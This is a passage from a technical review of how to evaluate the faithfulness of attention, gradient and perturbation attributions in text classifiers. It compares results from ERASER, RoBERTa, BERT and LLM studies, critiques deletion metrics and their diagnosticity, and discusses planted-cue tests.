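| MultiRC | 22.9% | Strong | Dependent on each other |
| FEVER | 24.0% | Strong | Dependent on each other |
| e-SNLI | 25.2% | Mixed | Dependent on each other |

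The scores also vary with the model. In five of the six datasets, human rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with two much simpler and less accurate classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. Normalising by the null difference largely removes this pattern, so the pattern reflects the models' confidence on little text more than it reflects the human marks. With or without normalisation, an attribution can match people's marks perfectly and still get a mediocre deletion score, and an evaluator who treats human rationales as the correct answer will sometimes reward the wrong attribution.

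### Agreement and faithfulness in language models

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured agreement and faithfulness on the same language models. They prompted Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to classify texts and computed attributions for the label word. They selected as many top-ranked words as people had marked in that text. They also asked each model to list the same number of important words itself. To measure faithfulness, they masked the selected words and counted decision flips. After fine-tuning on e-SNLI, the results were:

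| Source of the words | Token F1, Mistral | Token F1, Llama-2 | Token F1, Llama-3 | Flips, Mistral | Flips, Llama-2 | Flips, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .42 | .33 | .29 | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Gradient | .50 | .47 | .45 | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Input × gradient | .43 | .46 | .49 | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| The model's own list | .35 | .44 | .30 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Random choice | .27 | .27 | .27 | 27% | 27% | 28% |
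| People | – | – | – | 50% | 50% | 51% |

In Llama-3, raw attention was barely better than a random choice on either measure. In Mistral it was clearly better on both.

The two measures mostly move together here, as expected if fine-tuning taught the models to use the words that people mark. Masking the human rationales flipped at least as many e-SNLI predictions as masking the words selected by any attribution method. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods consistently fall short of human rationales, which slightly overstates their results. Across three models and three datasets, human rationales came first in seven of nine cases. With Mistral, they tied with the gradient on e-SNLI and ranked below both gradient attributions on the classification of medical biographies.

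The Llama-2 column gives a reason not to infer faithfulness from agreement. The model's own list matched people's marks almost as well as the gradient did (.44 against .47), but masking the listed words flipped fewer predictions than masking the gradient's (33% against 47%). Part of the gap may come from the masking, since the models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text. We would also expect a model trained on human writing to produce a list that sounds right to people, even if it had no access to how it made the prediction.

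Mistral before fine-tuning is a more extreme case. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was 31%, about chance for three classes, and masking the entire input flipped none of its predictions. Yet the gradient attribution had a token F1 of .46, far above the .27 for random words. The attributions in the agreement test were for the correct label, which was often not the one Mistral predicted, so they may have picked out relevant words that didn't affect its prediction. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have accepted an explanation of predictions that didn't change when the input was masked.

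### What a high or low score can establish

A high agreement score is reasonable evidence that readers will find a heat map sensible and can relate it to their own view of the text. That has some value, for instance in a tool that helps people find the relevant passage in a long document. A high score is weaker evidence that the map will help readers judge whether the model is right. Testing that would take an experiment with readers.

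Agreement with human marks does not by itself show what the model relied on, because highlights can match the marks without depending on the model. A fixed list of sentiment words would match many of the marks in film reviews, but it would produce the same highlights for every classifier. Low agreement does not show that an attribution is unfaithful, either. LIME would score badly against human marks on the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host", even though its attribution revealed a real flaw. The same can happen when the model's prediction is wrong. If a model calls the ten-token review negative because of "thin", an attribution that ranks "thin" first is correct but gets no credit for it when the human marks support the positive label.

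Agreement is more informative once other tests have given some reason to think the attribution is faithful. It can then indicate whether the *model* uses the right evidence, and a low score is a reason to look for a shortcut in the training data. Consistent with this use, Fayyaz and colleagues found that as they fine-tuned the three models on FEVER, the agreement between input × gradient and people's marks rose with accuracy (correlations of .70 to .97). The agreement between the models' own lists and people's marks showed no such consistent trend, and on e-SNLI it tended to fall as accuracy rose.

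## Comparing attention with gradient and perturbation attributions

Agreement with human judgments is a weak guide to faithfulness, so comparisons between attributions rely mainly on deletion tests. DeYoung and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind on the seven ERASER datasets.

### ERASER's baseline results

Their classifiers are not plain transformers. BERT processes the text first, an LSTM then reads BERT's output in both directions, and a single attention layer combines the results into one vector for the classifier. "Attention" here means one weight per token, as in Jain and Wallace's models, and each weight applies to a vector that BERT and the LSTM have already mixed. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better), both averaged over ERASER's cut-offs:

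| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | .129 / .097 | .142 / .112 | .187 / .093 | .058 / .330 |
| FEVER | .037 / .122 | .059 / .136 | .212 / .014 | .034 / .122 |
| MultiRC | .036 / .052 | .077 / .064 | .213 / −.079 | .029 / .081 |
| CoS-E | .080 / .217 | .124 / .226 | .223 / .143 | .072 / .224 |
| e-SNLI | .105 / .583 | .180 / .472 | .437 / .389 | .081 / .487 |

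LIME has the best comprehensiveness on all five datasets, followed by gradients, attention and random scores, in that order. Attention is a close third only on the film reviews. On the other four datasets, it beats random scores by only .003 to .024, while LIME beats them by .15 to .36.

Attention does better than gradients on sufficiency for four of the five datasets. This is a modest result, since gradients do worse than random scores on FEVER and CoS-E, and attention only matches random scores on FEVER. On e-SNLI, attention does clearly worse than random scores (.583 against .487), so its top tokens preserved less of the prediction than randomly chosen tokens did. One possible reason is that a large attention weight can reflect information from neighbouring words, which is lost when the evaluator keeps only the word at that position.

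The other two datasets, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, have texts of several thousand tokens, which were too long for BERT. DeYoung and colleagues used an LSTM on fixed word vectors, and it performed poorly on both tasks. Deleting tokens therefore changed its predictions little, but attention appears to agree with human marks far better than the other methods do. On BoolQ, its AUPRC is .525, against .072 for gradients, .073 for LIME and .074 for random scores. On Evidence Inference it is .506, and no other score exceeds .016.

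Attention's areas under the precision-recall curve, .506 on Evidence Inference and .525 on BoolQ, may be artefacts. If the model gave every token the same attention weight, any cut-off would select either nothing or the whole text, so the curve would have only two points. Precision is 1 by convention at a recall of 0, and equals the share of the text that people marked at a recall of 1. The area under a straight line between these points is the average of 1 and that share. People marked about 1.4% of the text in Evidence Inference and 7.1% in BoolQ, which would give areas of .507 and .536, close to the reported values. Attention's comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference (−.002, against −.001 for random scores) is also consistent with nearly uniform weights. Confirming this would require checking the weights, but the two areas are poor evidence that attention picks out the text people marked.

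DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees better with people than the other attributions do, in line with earlier work that found it plausible but not faithful. Results on the five datasets tested with BERT only partly support the conclusion about agreement. Attention has the highest AUPRC on film reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, but LIME has the highest on FEVER and e-SNLI. On FEVER, attention scores .235, slightly below the .244 for random scores.

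### The same contest in RoBERTa

Wang and colleagues tested attention inside a transformer. They used last-layer attention and added up the pieces of each word. They compared this with integrated gradients and with LIME, which used 5,000 altered versions of each text. One task was sentiment in film reviews, and the other was deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. The rationale was the top 20% of tokens for sentiment and the top 50% for the question pairs, matching the average share that people marked. The table again gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency:

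| Task and RoBERTa size | Attention | Integrated gradients | LIME | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, base | .128 / .267 | .392 / .059 | .568 / .032 | .251 / .084 |
| Sentiment, large | .095 / .301 | .260 / .130 | .505 / .053 | .234 / .086 |
| Question pairs, base | .337 / .185 | .478 / .153 | .509 / .064 | .418 / .075 |
| Question pairs, large | .399 / .136 | .400 / .224 | .524 / .019 | .420 / .085 |

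There is no random baseline, but the words that people marked can serve as a reference. On sentiment, deleting attention's top tokens lowered the probability at most half as much as deleting those words. The people who marked them had never seen the model, so deriving attributions from its internals didn't help much.

Attention comes closer on the question pairs, and in the large model it beats integrated gradients on sufficiency. Wang and colleagues think this is because attention between the two sentences matters more in such tasks. The length of the rationale may also contribute. When an evaluator deletes half of a short question pair, even a mediocre ranking will remove many of the important words, which leaves less room for attributions to differ. A random baseline would have helped separate these explanations.

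The order was the same on Chinese sentiment texts. With the base model, comprehensiveness was .320 for attention, .489 for integrated gradients and .660 for LIME, although the classifier labeled only about 60% of these texts correctly.

The study also reports "attention" scores for LSTMs, but these shouldn't count as evidence for or against attention. As the paper describes it, the LSTM sentiment classifier predicts from the last hidden vector. The attention weights are dot products between that vector and the vector at each token, so they measure a similarity that the classifier doesn't use to predict.

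Despite the numbers in the table, Wang and colleagues conclude that attention is more faithful than integrated gradients. They rely on a different metric, which they call MAP, that measures whether an attribution stays consistent when an annotator slightly rewrites the text. For each i, they compute the share of the i top-ranked tokens in the rewritten text that are also among the i top-ranked tokens in the original, then average over all values of i. If the original ranking is "superb", "acting", "film" and the new one is "acting", "superb", "film", the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the score is .67.

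On the sentiment task with RoBERTa-large, attention had the highest stability score at 75.9%, followed by LIME at 62.9% and integrated gradients at 40.6%. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness. An attribution that ranked words alphabetically would be very stable under small rewrites while containing no information about the model.

### Gradients against perturbations

ERASER's results and those for RoBERTa both favour LIME over gradients. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite. It did not test attention, but its results are relevant to choosing which methods to compare attention with.

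They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They replaced the top-ranked 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 100% of tokens with a mask token, and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1. A low area is good, because it means that performance fell early. The results for BERT, averaged over five random seeds, were:

| Attribution | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
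|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input × gradient, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

A gradient method gives each token several hundred values, and "norm" and "mean" are two ways of reducing them to a single score. Input × gradient is the best method on e-SNLI and tweets when it uses the norm, but with the mean it is no better than random scores on e-SNLI and barely better on tweets. An evaluator's conclusion about gradients could therefore depend on which version they compared with attention.

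Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradients did as well with the mean as with the norm on e-SNLI.

On film reviews, no attribution did noticeably better than random scores with BERT, and leave-one-out did much worse. The test set has only 199 reviews and the results varied a lot between seeds, so small differences mean little. A long review usually repeats its verdict in many words, so deleting any one of them hardly changes the model's output, and leave-one-out has to rank hundreds of tiny effects.

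Gradients also required much less computation than the perturbation methods. For BERT on e-SNLI, leave-one-out needed about twelve times as much as a gradient. On film reviews, LIME needed roughly 750 times as much.

### Whether deletion favours its own kind

LIME and leave-one-out delete words and measure the change in the output, as does the comprehensiveness metric. If the evaluator deletes only the top token and uses the same replacement rule as leave-one-out, comprehensiveness equals that token's leave-one-out score. No other attribution can then score higher than leave-one-out, whether or not the output fell because evidence was removed.

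Leave-one-out is guaranteed to find the single token whose deletion lowers the probability most, but not the best set of several tokens. Suppose a review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "fun". Deleting "fun" lowers the probability by .10, while deleting "superb" or "moving" alone lowers it by .04, because each makes up for the other. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "fun" first. If deleting "fun" and "superb" together lowers the probability by .15, and deleting "superb" and "moving" lowers it by .50, then a method that ranks "superb" and "moving" highest does much better than leave-one-out when two tokens are deleted.

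LIME handles this better because it deletes words in groups. It also learns from incomplete texts that resemble those used in a deletion test. If the model favours one class whenever a sentence is broken in a certain place, LIME can learn this and give the words there a high score. It will then do better on the deletion test because it has predicted how the model responds to broken sentences.

LIME estimates which deletions would change the prediction, so its good score is appropriate for someone who wants to know that. The advantage is unfair only if the score is supposed to describe how the model used the complete text.

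Perturbation attributions seem to carry extra information about the model's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues tried to predict BERT's confidence on e-SNLI from the gaps between a text's attribution scores for different classes, after balancing high-confidence and low-confidence examples. The average error was .136 for LIME and .224 for leave-one-out, both perturbation methods, compared with about .26 for the norm-based gradients and .276 for random scores. They had expected the perturbation methods to do better because these methods compute attributions from changes in confidence.

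The best evidence on the size of the advantage comes from the counterfactually trained models of Hase and colleagues, whose training included incomplete texts. On SNLI, LIME scored .48 higher than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness in ordinary models and .32 higher in the counterfactually trained ones, a lead about a third smaller. The two sets of models may also rely on different words, so this comparison gives only a rough estimate of how much unfamiliar inputs contribute. Still, most of LIME's lead does not seem to come from them.

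Sharing a method with the metric doesn't guarantee that an attribution will score well. Leave-one-out did poorly with BERT, where it replaced each token with a zero value while the metric used a mask token. An evaluator could create the same kind of mismatch on purpose by computing LIME with one replacement rule and scoring it with another. If LIME still beat attention, a shared rule couldn't explain its lead, although both rules may still break the text in similar places.

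### Attributions that follow the vectors

The comparisons so far used raw attention. ALTI and DecompX start from the same attention layers but track how much each token contributes to the vectors. In their own evaluations, Ferrando and colleagues found ALTI more faithful than gradient methods, and Modarressi and colleagues found that DecompX did better than both gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also reports a faithfulness test in which Value Zeroing did better than the methods it was compared with.

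Researchers who propose a method usually choose the datasets and baselines used to test it, so results from other groups deserve more weight. Edin and colleagues' tests on longer Yelp reviews provide independent support for DecompX. Ferreira and colleagues evaluated ALTI independently, but their results cover only its agreement with human annotations.

Value Zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other positions change, so it would have much the same advantage as leave-one-out in a test that blocks attention to tokens.

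These results suggest that the attention layers themselves are probably not the reason raw attention scores poorly. The layers contain at least some of the information about which tokens mattered, but the attention weights alone are not enough to recover it.

### Changing the model instead of the attribution

Another response is to train models whose attention weights are better explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiply each attention weight by a learned, task-specific factor. The factor depends on the word's own embedding and not on its context, so it ties the score to the word at that position, which may counteract some of the mixing. They tested three versions with five encoders, including BERT, on five datasets. Attention became more faithful without a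 loss of accuracy and outperformed three standard alternatives. The result applies only to models trained with the extra factor.

In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) keep the architecture fixed and change the speed of learning. An attention layer's queries and keys determine which words it attends to, and its values and output matrix determine how those words affect the output. If the values and output matrix learn quickly, the model can make a confident prediction with only a little attention on the relevant words, and training then does little to increase that attention. If they learn slowly, the model has to compensate by putting more attention on those words.

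They work this out for a one-layer model with idealised data. Suppose a text has m relevant and n irrelevant tokens, and the queries and keys have learned to score each relevant token higher by μ. The share of attention on the relevant tokens is:

α = m·e^μ / (m·e^μ + n)

With 5 relevant and 50 irrelevant tokens, α rises from .09 at the start, when μ is 0, to .67 when μ reaches 3 and .94 when μ reaches 5. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that, until attention saturates, μ grows in proportion to the square of the logarithm of training time, multiplied by the ratio of the two learning rates. The strength of the output part grows only in proportion to the logarithm. Two models can therefore both reach a loss near zero, one with almost uniform attention and the other with nearly all of its attention on the relevant tokens.

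They then trained small transformers on three real tasks and multiplied the learning rate of the queries and keys by 20 to 100. The subject-verb task asks whether a verb should be singular or plural, and HateXplain consists of social media posts labelled for hate speech. (The SQuAD model generates its answers to questions and is not a classifier.) The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five seeds:

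| Task | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, faster | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | .38 ± .03 | .53 ± .03 | .69 ± .01 | .59 ± .07 |
| Subject-verb agreement | .24 ± .14 | .30 ± .01 | .24 ± .17 | .15 ± .06 |
| HateXplain | .40 ± .06 | .48 ± .03 | .41 ± .06 | .32 ± .05 |

Task performance stayed about the same or rose by around a point. Both faithfulness measures improved on every task, but the intervals for the two settings overlap on all but SQuAD.

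A bigger problem is that each row compares raw scores from two different models, which Edin and colleagues warn against. The model with sharper attention may simply rely on fewer words, and only normalised scores would show how much of the gain remains. The study convincingly shows that training speed changes how attention looks without much effect on accuracy. Vashisht and Ramaswamy themselves caution that sharper attention is not necessarily a trustworthy explanation.

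### The case for leaving attention aside

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that a developer who wants to know which input words a prediction relied on should use a method designed to answer that question, rather than attention. Gradient and perturbation attributions, which they call saliency methods, take account of the whole computation from input to output. An attention weight describes one step in the middle and applies to a vector that already mixes information from different tokens. Attention remains worth studying for anyone who wants to understand the attention mechanism itself.

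A common defence of attention is that the weights require no extra computation. That matters when the alternative is LIME with 5,000 model runs, but much less when it is a gradient, which takes a single backward pass.

A better reply is that an attribution can cover the whole computation and still be inaccurate. Gradients can vanish where the output is flat, and input × gradient fell from the best score to chance level when Atanasova and colleagues averaged instead of taking the norm. A developer who follows Bastings and Filippova's advice still has to find out which saliency method works on their model, using the same tests needed for attention.

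The distinction between attention attributions and gradient or perturbation attributions has also become less clear, since attention × gradient and DecompX with its classifier both take later computation into account. The argument that attention ignores later computation is strong against raw attention, particularly in deep models, but it gives no reason to reject these two methods.

### Which results hold across studies

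The most consistent finding is that raw attention scores lower than LIME on comprehensiveness. It did so on all seven ERASER datasets and in all eight of Wang and colleagues' RoBERTa comparisons, counting both languages. Hsia and colleagues found the same with unmodified BERT classifiers on film reviews and BoolQ. However, all of these tests delete tokens, so LIME's built-in advantage may have widened the gap each time. The agreement between studies is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the number of results suggests.

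Gradient methods usually score better than raw attention too, but with more exceptions. Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness in seven of the eight RoBERTa comparisons. In the eighth, a Chinese one, the two methods have identical values on both measures, which may be a copying error. Attention scored better than integrated gradients in Hsia and colleagues' BoolQ model and, on average, in Liu and colleagues' vision-language transformers. It also had the best score on five of eight datasets when Madsen and colleagues retrained BiLSTMs after each deletion. On sufficiency, attention mostly scored better than simple gradients in ERASER, though often by less than .02.

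Whether LIME or gradient attributions are more faithful is not settled. LIME ranked higher in ERASER and with RoBERTa, while norm-based gradients ranked higher with BERT in Atanasova and colleagues' study. The studies differ in how they replace tokens, how they turn a gradient into one score, and whether they measure the model's probability or its F1, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order.

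How attention is converted into token attributions can matter more than whether the attributions come from attention, gradients or perturbations. In the transformers Liu and colleagues tested, Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method scored more than twice as high on comprehensiveness as integrated gradients, while rollout scored well below integrated gradients.

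## Deciding which metric to trust when metrics disagree

Two metrics can give opposite results even when the model, the text and the attributions stay the same. Chan and colleagues scored four attributions of a small convolutional network's prediction for the film-review snippet "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". On sufficiency, leave-one-out came first, followed by integrated gradients, the plain gradient and LIME. On the share of tokens that an evaluator has to delete, from the top of the ranking down, before the decision flips, LIME and leave-one-out swapped places and the other two stayed where they were.

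### Where the disagreement comes from

Redundant evidence is a common cause of disagreement between metrics. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two inputs is enough for a prediction, the one removed first looks useless in a deletion test. That same input still gets the best possible sufficiency score, because it preserves the prediction on its own.

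Metrics also use different parts of the ranking. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend mostly on the top few tokens, while the flip metric deletes tokens until the predicted class changes, running the model once per deletion. On film reviews averaging 193 tokens, Chan and colleagues counted 79 runs per text, so the result often depends on the order of dozens of mid-ranked words.

Metrics can also disagree because comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted class's probability falls, while flip metrics count only changes of class. In binary classification, a fall from .95 to .55 adds a lot to comprehensiveness without flipping the decision, while a fall from .55 to .45 adds little but does flip it. Over a whole dataset, one attribution method can therefore rank above another on comprehensiveness because it does better on confident predictions, and below it on flips because it does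 worse on close ones.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator restores each token before deleting the next. In a cumulative test, where deleted tokens stay out, a token's measured effect depends on which others are already missing. The lowest-ranked tenth of the tokens is deleted after the other nine tenths, when the model's confidence in its original prediction may already be too low to fall much further.

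### Testing a metric against random scores

Chan and colleagues reason that a metric should at least rate an attribution computed from the model above a list of random numbers. They call the probability that it makes the right choice *diagnosticity*:

D(F) = P(metric F rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

The estimate of D(F) uses pairs in which u is very probably more faithful, since nobody can guarantee that it is. If the chance of a wrong pair is below ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

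For each dataset and model, they drew 8,000 pairs. One member of each pair was an attribution by a randomly chosen method: LIME, leave-one-out, or one of two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients. The other was a list of random scores for the same text. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each metric rated the real attribution higher, for BERT, and the average number of model runs per text:

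| Metric | SST | IMDB | AG News | Average | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 87 |
| Share of tokens to a flip | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 39 |
| Correlation with single deletions | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 87 |
| Flip on the top token | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 1 |

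Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are among the most diagnostic metrics and need few model runs. Monotonicity adds tokens from least to most important and correlates their scores with the model's probability at each step. With the convolutional network, all three metrics averaged about 75% diagnosticity, so the choice between them there depends mostly on how many model runs each needs.

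The top-token flip's 8.1% is far below the 50% a coin toss would get, but a metric can score this low without favouring random scores, because a tie counts as a miss. Ties are common because deleting one token rarely flips a decision, so both members of a pair usually score zero. Suppose the real attribution's top token flips 10% of texts and a random token flips 2%, independently. The real attribution then scores higher in 9.8% of pairs, the random one scores higher in 1.8%, and the remaining 88.4% are ties.

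Across a thousand texts, the same rates would give about 100 flips versus 20, a difference that is easy to detect. Low diagnosticity is therefore a good reason not to use this metric on a single explanation, but a weaker reason not to use it for averages over a large dataset.

The higher figures, such as 76.7%, are also hard to interpret because we don't know what a perfect metric would score. Chan and colleagues presume that ε is small, but Atanasova and colleagues found that one version of input × gradient did no better than random scores with BERT on e-SNLI. If two of the six method versions in Chan and colleagues' pairs were no better than random, even a perfect metric would reach only 83%, because it could only guess on a third of the pairs.

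None of the six attribution methods was attention-based, so the results don't show whether these metrics can identify a good attention attribution. Two of the six, LIME and leave-one-out, delete tokens much as comprehensiveness does, which may have raised that metric's diagnosticity. Chan and colleagues' test also sets a low bar, since a metric only has to rate attributions above random scores. A metric can pass without being able to separate two reasonable attributions, which is what an evaluator choosing between attention × gradient and integrated gradients needs.

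### Why another study found much lower figures

Zhao and Aletras did include attention, and their figures are much lower. Averaged over five attributions, diagnosticity was .394 for normalised comprehensiveness and .529 for Soft-NC, their soft-deletion version. For sufficiency, the averages were .349 and .462. Three of these four averages are below the .5 expected by chance. With raw attention alone, diagnosticity was .404 for normalised comprehensiveness and .525 for Soft-NC.

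Ties probably explain part of this. Zhao and Aletras don't say how they treat ties, but their formula gives credit only when the metric scores the real attribution strictly higher. They also count any rise in probability as zero, so two attributions tie at zero if neither set of deletions lowers the probability. A metric that did no better than chance on untied pairs would get .394 if 21% of the pairs tied. Soft-NC randomly damages every token's embedding, which probably makes exact ties rarer, so some of its lead may come from breaking ties rather than from identifying better attributions.

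Zhao and Aletras also tested different attributions, leaving out LIME and leave-one-out, the two that most resemble a deletion test. Their data included medical abstracts and reading passages of over 300 tokens, where they suggest repetition causes problems. In one abstract about the drug aliskiren, much of the top 20% under DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method, consisted of repeats of "aliskiren", "from" and "in". The top 20% under random scores included a wider range of words, and its normalised comprehensiveness was slightly higher (.853 against .813).

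The cut-off, meaning the share of tokens included in the rationale, also matters. When Zhao and Aletras raised it, normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency rose but diagnosticity generally fell, because a long random rationale also contains plenty of evidence. A cut-off that produces high scores can therefore be a poor choice for distinguishing between attributions.

I would be wary of treating the gain from .394 to .529 as proof that soft deletion measures faithfulness better. In a news story about softball, integrated gradients gave the tokens nearly equal scores and got .997 on Soft-NC and .962 on Soft-NS, while random scores got .003 and .315. These high results may only reflect the soft metrics' bias towards high scores. The diagnosticity of Soft-NC also barely varied across the five attributions, ranging from .640 to .658 on AG News and from .397 to .415 on MultiRC. If Soft-NC tracked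 quality, I would expect the weaker attributions to beat random scores less often.

### Planting a cue that the model has to use

Evaluators can get something close to a correct answer by planting a cue in the text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted new tokens into copies of real texts and made the label depend on them. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In a harder version, that token matters only if a second one is also present, and in another, the label depends on the order of two tokens.

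They then made two checks. A model trained on the mixed data had to get close to 100% on texts with the cue, and a model trained only on the original data had to perform at chance on them. Both held, so the cue was necessary and the first model used it. The score is precision: the share of the top one or two tokens, depending on the size of the cue, that belong to the cue. For BERT, it was:

| Attribution | SST-2, one token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | IMDB, token in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
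|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 | .87 | .96 |
| Gradient, mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .41 | .38 | .41 |
| Input × gradient | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 |

The norm of the gradient was almost perfect at finding the cue, while the mean of the same gradient missed the cue more often than it found it. With an LSTM, by contrast, input × gradient found all single-token cues, and the gradient norm found only about half of the cue tokens in most of the harder cases. But input × gradient dropped to .35 when an IMDB cue depended on context, so a method that succeeds on the simplest cue may fail on a slightly harder one. Bastings and colleagues did not score attention, although their LSTM had an attention layer.

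Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The random labels matter because a model can ignore a planted cue if the original text is informative enough. They found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on telltale backgrounds, where a model could classify images accurately from the animal alone. In the beer reviews, only the articles could explain above-chance accuracy.

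A BiLSTM reached over 97% accuracy but put only 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Over eleven training runs, the articles' average share of attention was 10.3%. Another test used reviews in which the articles in one half depended on the label and those in the other half did not. One model put its attention almost exclusively on the label-dependent articles, but the pattern did not persist across ten more training runs of the same kind of model.

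This is strong evidence against using such a heat map to look for unknown artefacts, since the map barely showed the only thing the model could use. It is weaker evidence that the attention weights were irrelevant to the prediction. A BiLSTM passes information between positions, so attention to the word after "the" may well have captured information about "the" itself.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) reports the reverse problem. The researchers added the same four letters to every text, so the letters carried no information about the class, and let the model attend only to them and the first five tokens. More than half of the attention went to the letters, in proportions that differed by class. The model apparently used the pattern of weights to encode information about the sentence. A heat map would highlight "A" or "B" without showing which words in the sentence mattered.

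The closest result for a transformer comes from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews with planted actors' names. Even with the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping in the actor associated with negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. A few heads in the late layers, one in particular, put extra attention on the planted name and pushed the prediction towards the label associated with it. An evaluator could have seen the cue in attention, but would have needed to know which heads to look at, and averaging over all heads could easily have diluted it.

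Eshuijs and colleagues object that earlier studies planted extreme cues. A new token that always determines the label is easier to learn, and perhaps easier to find, than a tendency spread over many ordinary words. Madsen and colleagues also question whether such results carry over to the model of interest, and that doubt remains. Zhou and colleagues suggest using planted cues to calibrate the metrics, which I think is the best use of them. An evaluator can train a model with a known cue, rank the attributions by how well they find it, and see which deletion metrics give a similar ranking.

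### Changing the metric to change the winner

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a deletion metric is itself an attribution method, because it assigns importance to a group of tokens by deleting them. Comparing an attribution with it then measures how similar two attribution methods are. They tested three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier: leave-one-out, which deletes a word; Marg, which fills the gap with words that BERT considers likely; and HEDGE, which scores a span by replacing everything outside it with padding. Higher is better throughout:

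| Attribution | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad low-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | .541 | .378 | .935 |
| Marg | .477 | .391 | .928 |
| HEDGE | .466 | .324 | .978 |

Each attribution method scores highest on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attributions.

That seems too strong to me. How a model responds to a deletion is a fact about the model, even if it doesn't fully show what the model relied on. The last column also changes more than the replacement rule, since it removes the low-ranked words instead of the top ones. HEDGE came last in every test that removed the top words, under both replacement rules and both ways of summarising the results, so part of the ranking held. But the experiment does show that results from one replacement rule aren't enough to declare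 leave-one-out or Marg the winner.

Ju and colleagues also criticise metrics that reward an attribution for staying the same when someone slightly rewrites the text. The model may have used different evidence for the new version, and then the attribution should change. An unchanged prediction is only weak evidence that the model reasoned the same way, because with two classes even random reasoning gives the same answer half the time. This is a further reason to discount attention's good stability score in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

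### Taking the size of the scores into account

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose SaCo, a metric for image classifiers that, unlike AOPC, uses the size of the scores as well as their order. They sort the pixels by score into equal-sized groups and replace one group at a time, leaving the others intact. Then they compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score has at least as large an effect on the prediction, the difference between the two scores is added to a total. Otherwise, it is subtracted. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute differences gives a value between −1 and 1, with higher values indicating a more faithful attribution.

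Suppose three groups have scores of .6, .3 and .1, and replacing them lowers the probability by .20, .25 and .05. The top two groups are in the wrong order, so SaCo subtracts the difference between their scores, .3. The other two pairs are in the right order and add .5 and .2. Dividing the total by the sum of the three differences gives .4/1.0, or .40. Another attribution with the same order but scores of .40, .35 and .25 gets .20/.30, or .67, because the scores of its misordered groups differ by only .05. A metric based on rank alone would give both attributions the same result.

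In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, cumulatively removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by a good attribution, raw attention or random scores, so all three had a high AOPC. Across their datasets, random scores sometimes beat established methods on the existing metrics, but their SaCo was near zero. Integrated gradients was the best method when Wu and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and the worst when they removed the least important first.

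They also compared ways of using attention, averaged over three vision transformers on ImageNet:

| Layers | Attention alone | Attention with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | .18 | .38 |
| All layers | .25 | .46 |

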